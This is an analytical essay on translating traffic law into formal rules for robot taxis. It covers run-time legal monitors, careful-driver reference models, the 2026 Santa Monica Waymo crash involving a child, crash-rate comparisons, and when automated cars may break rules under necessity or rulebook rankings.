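Once a rule is written as a formula, a computer can check whether recorded human drivers obeyed it. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles on motorways, each recorded for several seconds. Only 62.92% kept a safe distance throughout, 77.92% kept to the speed limit, and 36.56% obeyed all eight rules tested.

The rules on stopping, on reversing and turning, and on forming an emergency lane each scored 100%, but only because the situations they cover never arose. A rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false. The emergency-lane rule, for example, applies only in congested or slow traffic, so its score here is no evidence of how drivers behave in a jam.

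Esterle and colleagues avoided this by counting violations only over the time when a rule applied. In recordings of merging traffic, drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The motorway figure was higher, with more than a third of vehicles failing, because a vehicle failed there if it was too close even for a moment.

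*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers departed from a safety-distance rule, using 14.3 million data points from Waymo's published traffic recordings. On a scale where 1 means strict compliance, the overall score was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, most of the others departed from it slightly, and hardly any scored below 0.4. Some of the lowest scores came from faulty detections in which two vehicles seemed to overlap.

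### Monitoring a car as it drives

A run-time monitor applies such formulas to the car's speed, position and surroundings while the car is moving, and reports any breach. It does not have to steer, so an operator can add it to a driving system whose inner workings nobody can read.

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) describes a monitor for Chinese traffic law. Each rule has a trigger, which determines whether the rule applies, and a judgement, which the monitor makes only if the trigger is true. Triggers can build on one another. For example, overtaking involves two lane changes, each of which involves crossing a line, so a car that touches no line needs none of these checks.

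Chinese law, like German law, contains vague terms. It forbids drivers to drive "on" a lane line or to "impede" others when changing lanes. Yu and colleagues derived limits for such terms from drone recordings of four highways and four urban junctions. They used two principles, "no crashes" and "no changes", the second meaning that a manoeuvre should not make another driver brake or swerve noticeably. The limits included:

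- Six seconds on a lane line, because 99% of recorded lane changes took no longer than that to cross it.
- A gap to the car behind, in the lane the driver is moving into, of just under 14 metres at equal speeds. It grows by 3.4 metres for every metre per second by which that car is faster, up to 50 metres.
- A difference of 3.4 seconds between the times at which a left-turning car and an oncoming car would reach the point where their paths cross.

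They then ran the monitor on the recordings, treating each human-driven vehicle in turn as the car under examination:

| Rule | Cases checked | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Room for the car behind when changing lanes | 3,729 | 18.9% |
| Time spent on a lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Running a red light | 12,994 | 4.2% |
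| Giving way when turning left | 5,467 | 1.9% |

Finally, they installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial truck and staged three violations on a test road. In one, the truck caught up with a slower car. The monitor reported a breach when the gap fell below 50 metres and stopped reporting it nine seconds later, when the truck changed lanes. Each computation took about 1.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use while driving.

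The thresholds are less convincing. Yu and colleagues want few false alarms because a government might use the monitor to penalise companies. But their limit for lane changes wrongly flagged 160 of the manoeuvres used to set it and missed only eight real violations. Many of the lane changes in the table may therefore have been harmless. The limit for left turns, by contrast, produced nine false alarms and missed 42 violations.

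One solution is to use two limits instead of one. The workshop proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues describe a project in which a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company helped formalise 111 German traffic rules, each in two versions. One version detects only certain compliance and the other only certain violations, so cases in between get no verdict. A robot taxi could use the first version to plan its driving, in line with Prakken's cautious policies, and the authorities could use the second to decide when to penalise it.

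Newer monitors are designed to act earlier or to handle uncertainty. *ProbGuard* (2025) covers rules that require a response within a set time, such as moving off after a light turns green. A counter starts when the light changes, and the monitor estimates how likely the car is to be still standing when the time runs out, so it can warn before the car breaks the rule. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the German safe-distance rule to check the decisions of a language model that plans the car's manoeuvres. *SENTIL* (2026) checks statements about probability, such as that the chance of avoiding a collision stays above some level. Running on a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, it monitored 60 requirements during two hours of real driving. It recorded 23 violations, three of them when the chance of avoiding a collision fell too low while the car was merging into dense traffic.

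In 2026, Jian and colleagues also used the monitor to test how 20 automated driving systems dealt with simulated road users on real roads. More than half of the systems failed to yield to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians on a crossing. The researchers suspect that many systems represent road users only as physical objects, without their legal priority. If so, a car could keep the correct distance from an ambulance and still fail to let it through.

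### Satisfying the formula and driving badly

A car can pass every check and still drive badly. In their motorway rules, for example, Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and almost equal braking, at 10.0 metres per second squared for the car being checked and 10.5 for the one ahead. With these values, two cars at 130 kilometres per hour need a gap of only 14 metres. In Germany, a human driver who follows that closely at that speed risks a month's driving ban.

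The same rule set also requires a car to preserve the flow of traffic, but it allows speeds up to 15 metres per second below the expected speed. A taxi with a clear road ahead and no speed limit could drive at 80 kilometres per hour, about 50 below the recommended speed, and still comply. This margin may help explain why 99.79% of the recorded vehicles passed.

Designers can respond by tightening these figures and adding rules. Maierhofer and colleagues already have a rule against braking sharply without reason, which stops a car from securing its distance by endangering whoever is behind. But each added rule brings new thresholds and may conflict with the others, so designers then need a ranking of rules, or rulebook, to decide which takes priority. A distance formula is best understood as a minimum standard, because it rules out some dangerous driving but doesn't determine whether the rest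 is good.

A monitor that records only behaviour misses the reasons for it. The roadside cameras in Sartor and Wyner's system have this weakness, so a separate program assesses the car's justification. The cameras alone would not distinguish a taxi that crossed a stop line to make room for an ambulance from any other offender.

### Rules that most drivers break

Although 84% of drivers break the Chinese rule, the formula states it correctly. The regulation requires a gap of at least 50 metres on highways at speeds below 100 kilometres per hour, and it sets a minimum speed of 100 kilometres per hour for the left lane of a two-lane carriageway. The rule has no exception for congestion, and the recordings came from congested roads, where almost nobody could comply. One driver flagged by the monitor was travelling at 55.5 kilometres per hour, 19.7 metres behind the next car, which sounds like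 an ordinary traffic jam.

The speed limit, by contrast, can be taken literally, even though about 22% of the vehicles on the German motorways exceeded it.

The case for considering human behaviour is stronger where the law is vague, and the formulas need outside evidence. For two cars at 50 kilometres per hour, the values of Maierhofer and colleagues give a minimum gap of 4.6 metres. The RSS parameters that Yu and colleagues took from earlier studies give 45.8 metres, about ten times as much. Most drivers in their recordings failed the RSS test when changing lanes, usually without disturbing anyone.

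But those drivers were also lucky, which the recordings don't show. As Yu and colleagues note, vehicles on highways seldom brake sharply, so a short gap usually has no consequences. A few seconds of video per vehicle will contain almost none of the emergencies that the gap is meant for. A driver may follow too closely for years without finding out that the gap is too short, but the operator of a large fleet will find out much sooner and should therefore be cautious about copying the average gap.

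If the taxi keeps a longer gap, other drivers will move into it. Each time, the taxi has to drop back again, which may annoy the passenger and the drivers behind. Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated cars to obey the rules without disturbing traffic, since they react faster than people. This is plausible for a gap of 4.6 metres, which nobody can cut into, but much less so for one of 45.8 metres.

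## Careful driving as a legal and moral standard

A robot taxi can keep a long gap behind the car ahead, stay below the speed limit and still drive carelessly, for example when passing a school while parents are dropping off their children. The law deals with such driving through the duty of care, which requires people to act as a reasonably careful person would towards anyone they may injure. A driver who breaches this duty and injures somebody as a result is negligent and owes them compensation.

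Breaking a traffic rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for negligence. If a driver in California breaks a safety rule and injures somebody the rule exists to protect, the courts presume negligence, but the driver can rebut the presumption. Obeying the rules is not a complete defence, because a city sets a speed limit for a whole street in ordinary conditions and cannot change the sign each time cars queue and children climb out of them. California's traffic code therefore also forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent in the conditions, even below the posted limit.

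How much care is reasonable depends partly on the burden of taking it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in 1947. A person is careless to omit a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Passing 50 metres of stopped cars at 10 mph instead of 17 delays a taxi by less than five seconds, so even a tiny chance of killing a child would justify slowing down. Courts rarely do this calculation because nobody knows P for one driver on one morning, but an operator whose cars pass schools all day could estimate it.

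Morally, carelessness does not depend on whether anybody gets hurt. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a lorry driver who neglects a brake check and runs over a child. An equally negligent driver who met no child would have far less to regret, and Nagel called such differences moral luck. Legal liability for negligence also depends on this luck, because the law compensates only actual injuries. Luck mostly evens out across a large fleet, because if the same software drives past enough schools, a careless habit will sooner or later injure a child.

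### Four versions of the careful driver

The reasonable person in negligence law is an ideal, not a statistical average. Many drivers glance at their phones, but a court will still call it careless. The standard also makes no allowance for inexperience. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, so a robot taxi in its first week in a new city would probably not be treated more leniently.

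The UK's Automated Vehicles Act aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", almost the phrase British law uses to define careless driving. In June 2026 a UN forum approved a similar standard in the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the January draft, which specified a "competent and careful" driver.

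That leaves open how to measure such a driver. A British proposal from May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard. The manufacturer could use a reference driver model or a behaviour-based method, and would have to account for national differences.

According to Prakken's summary of Dutch case law, only a perfect driver can fully escape liability when two motor vehicles collide. The law is stricter still when a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist. Under Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's owner must pay for the injuries unless the accident was due to force majeure. Technical defects do not count as force majeure, and unusual weather generally does not either. A pedestrian's mistake counts only if it was so improbable that the driver could not reasonably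 have been expected to allow for it. If the pedestrian is under 14, the child must have acted with a recklessness close to intent. The justification is that cars are inherently dangerous and their drivers choose to accept the risk.

Article 185 mainly determines who pays, but Prakken also derives a rule of conduct from it. The driver should do everything reasonable to avoid collisions and should anticipate other people's mistakes, especially near bus stops, crossings and anything that blocks the view.

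Corner's *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* describes a proposal by Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, that machines should eventually set the standard for people. Abbott would first judge a self-driving car like a human driver, for example by whether it ran a red light without good reason, because proving a defect in its software is difficult and expensive. Once automation is practical, a person who causes an accident would be liable if a reasonable self-driving car would have avoided it. Abbott concedes that human drivers would then almost always be liable, since a self-driving car "could stop any accident" with its superhuman sensors and fast decisions.

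No existing car comes close to that. The proposal is also of little use for judging the robot itself. If a reasonable robot is one that drives as robots generally do, then Waymo's cars would largely be compared with each other, because Waymo runs most of America's robot taxis.

### A careful driver in simulation

To test a car in thousands of simulated situations, a regulator needs a careful driver that a computer can run. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) contains one. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at no more than 60 kilometres per hour, and forbids them to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide whether a collision was preventable, testers can check whether the model driver would have avoided it. If a car in the next lane begins to cut in, the model driver responds as follows:

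1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away.
4. Its braking rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

If the model driver is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when a car doing 30 starts to move into its lane, the gap between them shrinks by 8.3 metres every second. It shrinks by 9.6 metres before the model driver brakes and another 7.0 metres before the speeds match. A collision is therefore preventable if the initial gap is longer than about 16.5 metres, and a system that crashes in that case has performed worse than the model. With an initial gap of 12 metres, the crash would count as unpreventable.

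The values came largely from Japanese research, some of it in a driving simulator. A later version of the regulation added a second model, which brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on real near-crashes. They took 38 recordings in which an American driver had braked to avoid a car that cut in, removed the driver's braking, and let each model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three cases where they had not. The second braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

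The sample is small and leaves out drivers who swerved or were distracted, but three crashes in 38 is a poor result for a model of a careful driver. Regulators who relied on the model would excuse some crashes that ordinary attentive drivers avoid. The choice of test situations also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared real traffic scenes with the simplified versions that the regulation describes by a few parameters, and found that the simplification affected how the model drivers performed.

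Waymo's own model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it arises. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, say that no human drives at this level all the time, because everybody looks away from the road now and then. The model also has an advantage over people because the researchers simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best of the three outcomes.

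Waymo's software passes if it does at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar situations, even if it does worse in some variations. The tests begin when another road user does something surprising that calls for an urgent response. They therefore measure how well the car responds to danger, not whether a more careful driver would have avoided the danger altogether.

In June 2026, Waymo presented a successor called ReD, for "reference driver", that the company says can also anticipate risks (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model gauges an approaching vehicle by how fast its image grows, and simulates several things the vehicle might do next. At first it assumes that other drivers will follow the norms of the road, such as staying in their lane, but it drops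 this assumption once a driver breaks one. As events make its current plan look worse, it accumulates a quantity called surprise. When surprise passes a threshold, the model abandons the plan and searches for a new one.

In the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing the centre line. They then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. All three involve only vehicles, so the paper does not show how ReD would handle a child hidden behind a car. The model also reproduces how people typically respond, including participants in simulator studies, which may not be how a careful driver would respond. Waymo has an interest in where the benchmark is set. According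 to the preprint's competing-interests statement, four of the seven researchers worked for the company, which also funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology.

### The child on 24th Street

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo taxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road from behind a large Chevrolet SUV, the next car in the queue. The taxi hit her with the right side of its front, so she was almost past it. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

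These details come from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. A stricter zone, with a 15 mph limit, had ended about 40 feet earlier. The taxi could easily have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 by the time the girl appeared, so these figures do not show that it broke either limit.

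Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the lower speed may have spared her a serious injury.

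The estimate assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, disputes this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child was visible. A child appearing between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off, and anyone who steps out from behind an SUV appears suddenly. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that a careful driver might have chosen another street.

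If the taxi had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 and had started braking at the same point, it would probably have stopped just short of the girl. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 over some distance could have stopped completely within that distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. The human in Waymo's model, who slows only from 17 to 14, could have stopped from √(17² − 14²), or about 9.6 mph. Both thresholds should be somewhat higher, because a slower car also travels less far before it starts braking.

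A machine with quick reactions can therefore pass such a queue faster than a person and be equally safe. On these figures, the taxi was still going slightly too fast. That does not prove negligence, because the calculation uses hindsight. If the girl had run out a metre closer to the car, 15 mph would also have been too fast, and no speed above a crawl would have ruled out every collision. But the taxi had just stopped outside the school to let somebody out, so its operator can hardly claim that children on the next street were unforeseeable.

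The verdict on the crash depends on the standard. The taxi did better than a careful driver by the NIEON comparison. The company would almost certainly have to compensate the girl under Dutch law, because she was under 14 and at most careless. The result is open under the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because such a driver looks ahead as well as reacting well.

American investigators have focused on whether the driver anticipates hazards. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to posted speed limits. The notice mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and places the girl who was struck behind one of those vehicles. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video from the school and the taxi,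 instead describes vehicles queued at a stop sign. The NTSB's 3 March release did not determine a probable cause.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should publish the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records contained one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that critics wanted the service suspended, while some local safety advocates sided with Waymo.

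### When caution is careless

An operator that responded to Santa Monica by making its cars drive very slowly everywhere would breach other duties. When police stopped Google's slow test car in 2015, they applied California's rule against impeding traffic. The rule makes an exception where "the reduced speed is necessary for safe operation". This exception covers a taxi that slows to 10 mph beside a school queue, but not Google's car, which was slow only because of the company's general cap. Needless slowness can endanger people as well as delay them, because drivers stuck behind the car may attempt risky overtaking.

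During the power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and blocked them. The company explained afterwards that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it could go. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and the cars waited.

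Each request for help was a reasonable precaution for a single car. Human drivers do not all hesitate at a dark junction at the same time, so each one briefly holds up only a few others, whereas cars with the same software all hesitate at once. Whether requesting help is careful therefore depends on how many other cars are doing so, which no single car can determine from the street. The operator has the duty to plan for this, because a long power failure is foreseeable in a city prone to earthquakes and a blocked junction can delay an ambulance.

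The second UN driver model raises a similar concern. A car that had to match that model's early braking might brake for every vehicle that drifts slightly in its lane, and the drivers behind it would have to brake too.

### What the crash rates compare

Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Over the fleet's 271.3 million miles, that means about 180 such crashes instead of more than 1,000. Chance cannot explain this gap, because with 180 crashes, random variation would shift Waymo's rate by only about 15% in either direction.

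The comparison with human drivers is harder for minor bumps and for deaths. In 43% of the collisions that Waymo had to report, the impact changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, usually leaving only dents and scratches. People seldom report such bumps, and Waymo says it cannot yet estimate a reliable human rate for them. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few to detect even a halving of the rate.

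Some of the 180 crashes were someone else's fault, but so were some of the crashes in the human benchmark. Crash totals can also mislead because they grow with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* notes that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, although its crashes per million miles are falling.

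The larger problem is that the benchmark describes average drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or texting. The law compares the taxi with a careful driver, who would also have far fewer crashes than average. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 give some idea of the difference. The Robot Report gives the results:

| Simulated driver | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious injury risk |
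|---|---|---|
| NIEON, the attentive human | 62% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

NIEON failed to prevent 38% of the crashes and Waymo's software 25%, about a third fewer. This advantage is much smaller than Waymo's 82% advantage over the average driver on the road. The two figures measure different things, since one comes from simulated fatal crashes in a single suburb and the other from injuries in actual traffic. The simulations also cover only situations in which a human had already failed.

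### Does a good record excuse a particular crash?

An operator might argue that its safety record shows it has met its duty of care, which requires it to drive at least as safely as a careful person. It would say that its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and that in simulation they also outperform an attentive driver. It would conclude that the collision in Santa Monica was one of the few accidents that happen even with careful driving.

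Koopman replies that the public will judge whether a robot taxi is "better than a human driver" crash by crash. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed a legal version of this view, in which the automated driving system would be treated as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a person, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. A court would then only have to decide whether a human who drove the same way would have been negligent. Abbott's proposal starts in much the same way but goes on to hold people to the standard of machines, which Koopman and Widen's does not.

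Existing law mostly supports the view that a good safety record does not excuse a particular careless act. A driver who runs a red light and causes a crash is liable even after thirty years of spotless driving. Under California's rules of evidence, people cannot use evidence of a careful character to prove that they were careful on a given occasion. Greater safety for other people on other streets also does not justify the harm to the person who was hit, because she did not agree to trade her safety for theirs.

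Kusano and colleagues point to a practical difficulty with judging every situation separately. Nobody can outperform a reference driver in every variation of every scenario, particularly if the reference driver always gets the best of three manoeuvres. This is a good reason not to demand the best possible outcome in each crash. Negligence law, however, requires only reasonable care, and a careful driver can still have a bad outcome. UN Regulation 157 already combines overall and situation-by-situation assessment. To get approval, a manufacturer has to show that its system does not increase risk overall or in any relevant type of situation.

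A second reply is that liability for individual crashes could slow the spread of cars that save lives. This would be a serious objection if companies had to prove in advance that their cars would never drive negligently. But paying compensation after a crash does not take a car off the road, and an operator with few crashes will have few claims to pay. Such an operator could even gain an advantage over operators with worse records.

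The best argument for judging robot taxis by statistics is that their software follows general policies. A court can ask whether a human driver had a lapse, but the taxi on 24th Street had no lapse of that kind. Its software was applying its policy for passing stopped cars near a school, and thousands of other cars were running the same policy. We can tell whether a policy is careful only from its results over many cases. A single collision is weak evidence, since even an excellent policy will eventually produce one.

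This is right, but it means the relevant statistic is how often the cars hit or nearly hit children near schools, compared with careful drivers on the same streets at the same hours, rather than the fleet's overall average. A fleet can have a good average and still have a bad policy for rare situations, such as the closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban.

School buses may be another such situation. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars are safer around them than human drivers are, and has pointed out that none of its violations there caused a collision. Koopman answers that the available data suggest the cars are perhaps ten times worse. Even if the cars were safer than human drivers on school streets, Hand's test would still apply. If slowing down beside a queue of parents' cars delays the taxi by five seconds and prevents some of the remaining injuries, it is careless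 to leave it out of the driving policy.

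## When a driver may break a rule, and what it owes afterwards

A robot taxi that crosses a solid line to get past a stopped van seems to break a rule, but its manoeuvre can have any of four legal standings:

- Under a written exception, the driver breaks no rule at all. The same is true of a settled exception made by courts, such as the German one for parked vehicles.
- Necessity is a legal defence for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. The driver did break the rule but escapes punishment for it.
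- A tolerated violation is a breach that the law does not excuse but that other drivers accept and police rarely pursue.
- A plain violation is a breach with nothing to be said for it.

A programmer can turn an exception to a rule into a standing permission, even though necessity depends on the emergency at hand and other people can withdraw their tolerance at any time.

### The van, the queue and the wounded passenger

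Outside Germany, whether a car may legally pass the van depends on the local code. Some codes forbid driving into the oncoming lane except to avoid an obstruction. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) think a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction if the car can pass safely. Where the law has no exception, passing the van is at best a tolerated violation. Necessity does not excuse it, because waiting behind a van injures nobody.

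A taxi that keeps up with traffic at 70 miles per hour where the limit is 65 breaks the law as clearly as it would on an empty road. No exception covers this, and usually no emergency justifies it. It is tolerated anyway, though driving at 85 would not be.

Running a red light with a wounded passenger is the classic case for necessity. D'Amato and colleagues quote a Californian judge who wrote in 1987, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They take their account of the defence from Florida's standard jury instructions, which in substance require that:

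- the driver reasonably believed there was an emergency and had not intentionally caused it;
- it threatened significant harm to the driver or somebody else;
- the harm was real and imminent;
- the driver had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law;
- the harm avoided outweighs the harm done.

A robot taxi would struggle with the first and fourth conditions. It cannot judge how badly a passenger is bleeding, and a passenger in a hurry might lie. A remote assistant could look through a camera and ask questions, but could also call an ambulance, which might be a reasonable alternative to running the red light. The last condition limits how the taxi may cross. Creeping through an empty junction is easy to defend, but driving fast into an area the taxi cannot see is arguably negligent.

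Drivers also raise the defence of necessity after the event, when they admit the breach and a judge or jury decides whether it was justified. A robot taxi's software has to predict that verdict within a second or two.

### Breaking the code only to avoid a collision

D'Amato and colleagues, who include Christian Gerdes of Stanford University and engineers from Ford, want to limit departures from the traffic code to such emergencies. They treat driving as a social contract, whose terms include the duty of care and necessity as well as the code. Their principles are, in short:

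- Principle 0: the car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: it sets a traffic rule aside only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would do and obeying would cause greater harm.
- Principle 2A: otherwise it obeys every explicit rule.
- Principle 2B: where a rule calls for judgement, through words such as "practicable", it may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, if the risk is reasonable.

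The planner applies them by drawing two boundaries around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest distance that a careful driver would keep from others, and the collision envelope is little more than the car's own outline. If someone enters the duty-of-care envelope, the car has reason to restore the distance while obeying traffic rules. It may break a rule only if the planner predicts a breach of the collision envelope.

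Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the taxi to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the taxi may cross the line. If a car is coming, and swerving would bring it inside the duty-of-care envelope, the taxi must brake in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a large, very cautious envelope, such as the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, could rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have worked.

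Under these principles the taxi may not speed with the flow, and it may pass the van only if the law leaves room for it. More strangely, it has to wait at the red light with a wounded passenger, because no collision threatens the passenger and so Principle 1 does not apply. The principles are thus narrower than the defence they rest on, and they would not cover the drive to hospital that the paper itself cites. This may do little harm in a city with good ambulances, but on a remote road a passenger could die as a result.

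The rival view, common in the industry, is that a robot taxi should drive like the people around it. Google said in 2014 that its test cars could exceed the speed limit by up to ten miles per hour when traffic did, because driving slower could be more dangerous. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach of nuTonomy, a self-driving company that wanted its cars to appear natural and fit the local driving culture. Some of the cars' settings, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, could come from data on local drivers.

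D'Amato and colleagues answer that the law offers no defence for ordinary speeding, however common it is. They add that obedient cars make law more effective, since a new speed limit would change how the whole fleet drives. They argue that a developer who finds a rule pointless should raise it with the regulator, because otherwise programmers choose which laws to follow.

This argument is convincing for speeding. A police officer who ignores someone driving at 70 in a 65 zone is forgiving one driver, whereas a company that programs the same margin into thousands of cars has adopted a policy of breaking the law. In California, the company would also have to reconcile that policy with its certificate of compliance with the Vehicle Code. Some limits may have been set in the expectation that people would exceed them a little, but in that case the limits should be changed.

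The van is a harder case for the strict view, because the van will be gone long before a regulator replies, and meanwhile the taxi holds up everyone behind it. D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may reduce mobility. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, proposes a middle course for such cases. It puts safety first but allows pragmatic actions when strict obedience would undermine important values, and limited departures from the rules when the car can justify them.

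### Does the law already contain the ethical reasons?

In Prakken's view, the demands of law and ethics almost completely coincide in traffic, because traffic ethics has to derive from the values that traffic law promotes, safety and efficiency. When a rule gives a bad result, the law usually provides a way to set it aside. Dutch law allows a person to violate a criminal provision when necessary to protect a legitimate interest, so a driver carrying a wounded person may drive safely through a red light. Courts can also use unwritten principles. Prakken cites an American case, made famous by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a man killed his grandfather and then claimed an inheritance from him. No written exception barred the claim, but the court rejected it because nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

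This works well for emergencies. It works less well for everyday cases that Prakken calls illegal but socially acceptable, such as speeding slightly in a queue of speeding cars or passing the van. Efficiency has value in both law and ethics, but not the same weight. Most people think that ten minutes behind a van is reason enough to cross an empty lane, while necessity requires a threat of serious harm.

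Dangers that the car created are another exception. A taxi that carelessly drove into danger may be unable to use the necessity defence in some states, but D'Amato and colleagues say that it should still break the traffic rule to avoid hitting someone. Punishing the earlier carelessness does not mean that the car should hit anybody. A designer who programmed the car to break rules only when the defence would succeed would get such cases wrong.

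Animals may be a third case. Florida's conditions mention harm only to people, so a driver who crosses a double line on an empty road to avoid hitting a dog would need another legal justification, such as an exception for obstructions. Few people would think the driver was wrong to cross, even if no exception applied.

Dutch law allows drivers to claim exceptional circumstances, but Prakken reports that courts seldom accept such claims in traffic cases. The term "legitimate interest" is also too open-textured for a car to apply directly, so someone has to decide in advance which interests outrank which rules.

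### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues offer a way to write such decisions down. Each of their rules gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance and a higher number means a worse breach. For a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour, the crudest score is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. But if the car has to exceed the limit, a large breach then scores the same as a small one. A better score multiplies the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess, so four seconds above the limit with a top speed of 55 would score 40.

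A rulebook is a set of these rules ranked by priority, though some pairs of rules may be unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

The stopped van shows how this works. Suppose a taxi should leave one metre beside the van. It can wait, squeeze past inside its lane with 40 centimetres to spare, or cross the line by 60 centimetres and leave the full metre. In a simplified version of an example by Censi and colleagues, three rules score the three manoeuvres:

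| | Do not stay blocked | Do not cross the line | Leave one metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the rule against staying blocked ranks above the other two, and neither of those ranks above the other, then squeezing past beats waiting because its better score for blockage matters more than its worse score for clearance. Crossing the line beats waiting for the same reason. Neither squeezing past nor crossing the line beats the other, so the rulebook leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

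If the rule on keeping clear of the van ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the taxi crosses the line. It squeezes past the van if the ranking is reversed. Censi and colleagues got both results when they tested the planner for their Renault Zoe test car on overtaking a stationary vehicle. If both rules rank above the rule against staying blocked, the taxi waits, as D'Amato and colleagues would require wherever the law makes no exception for the van.

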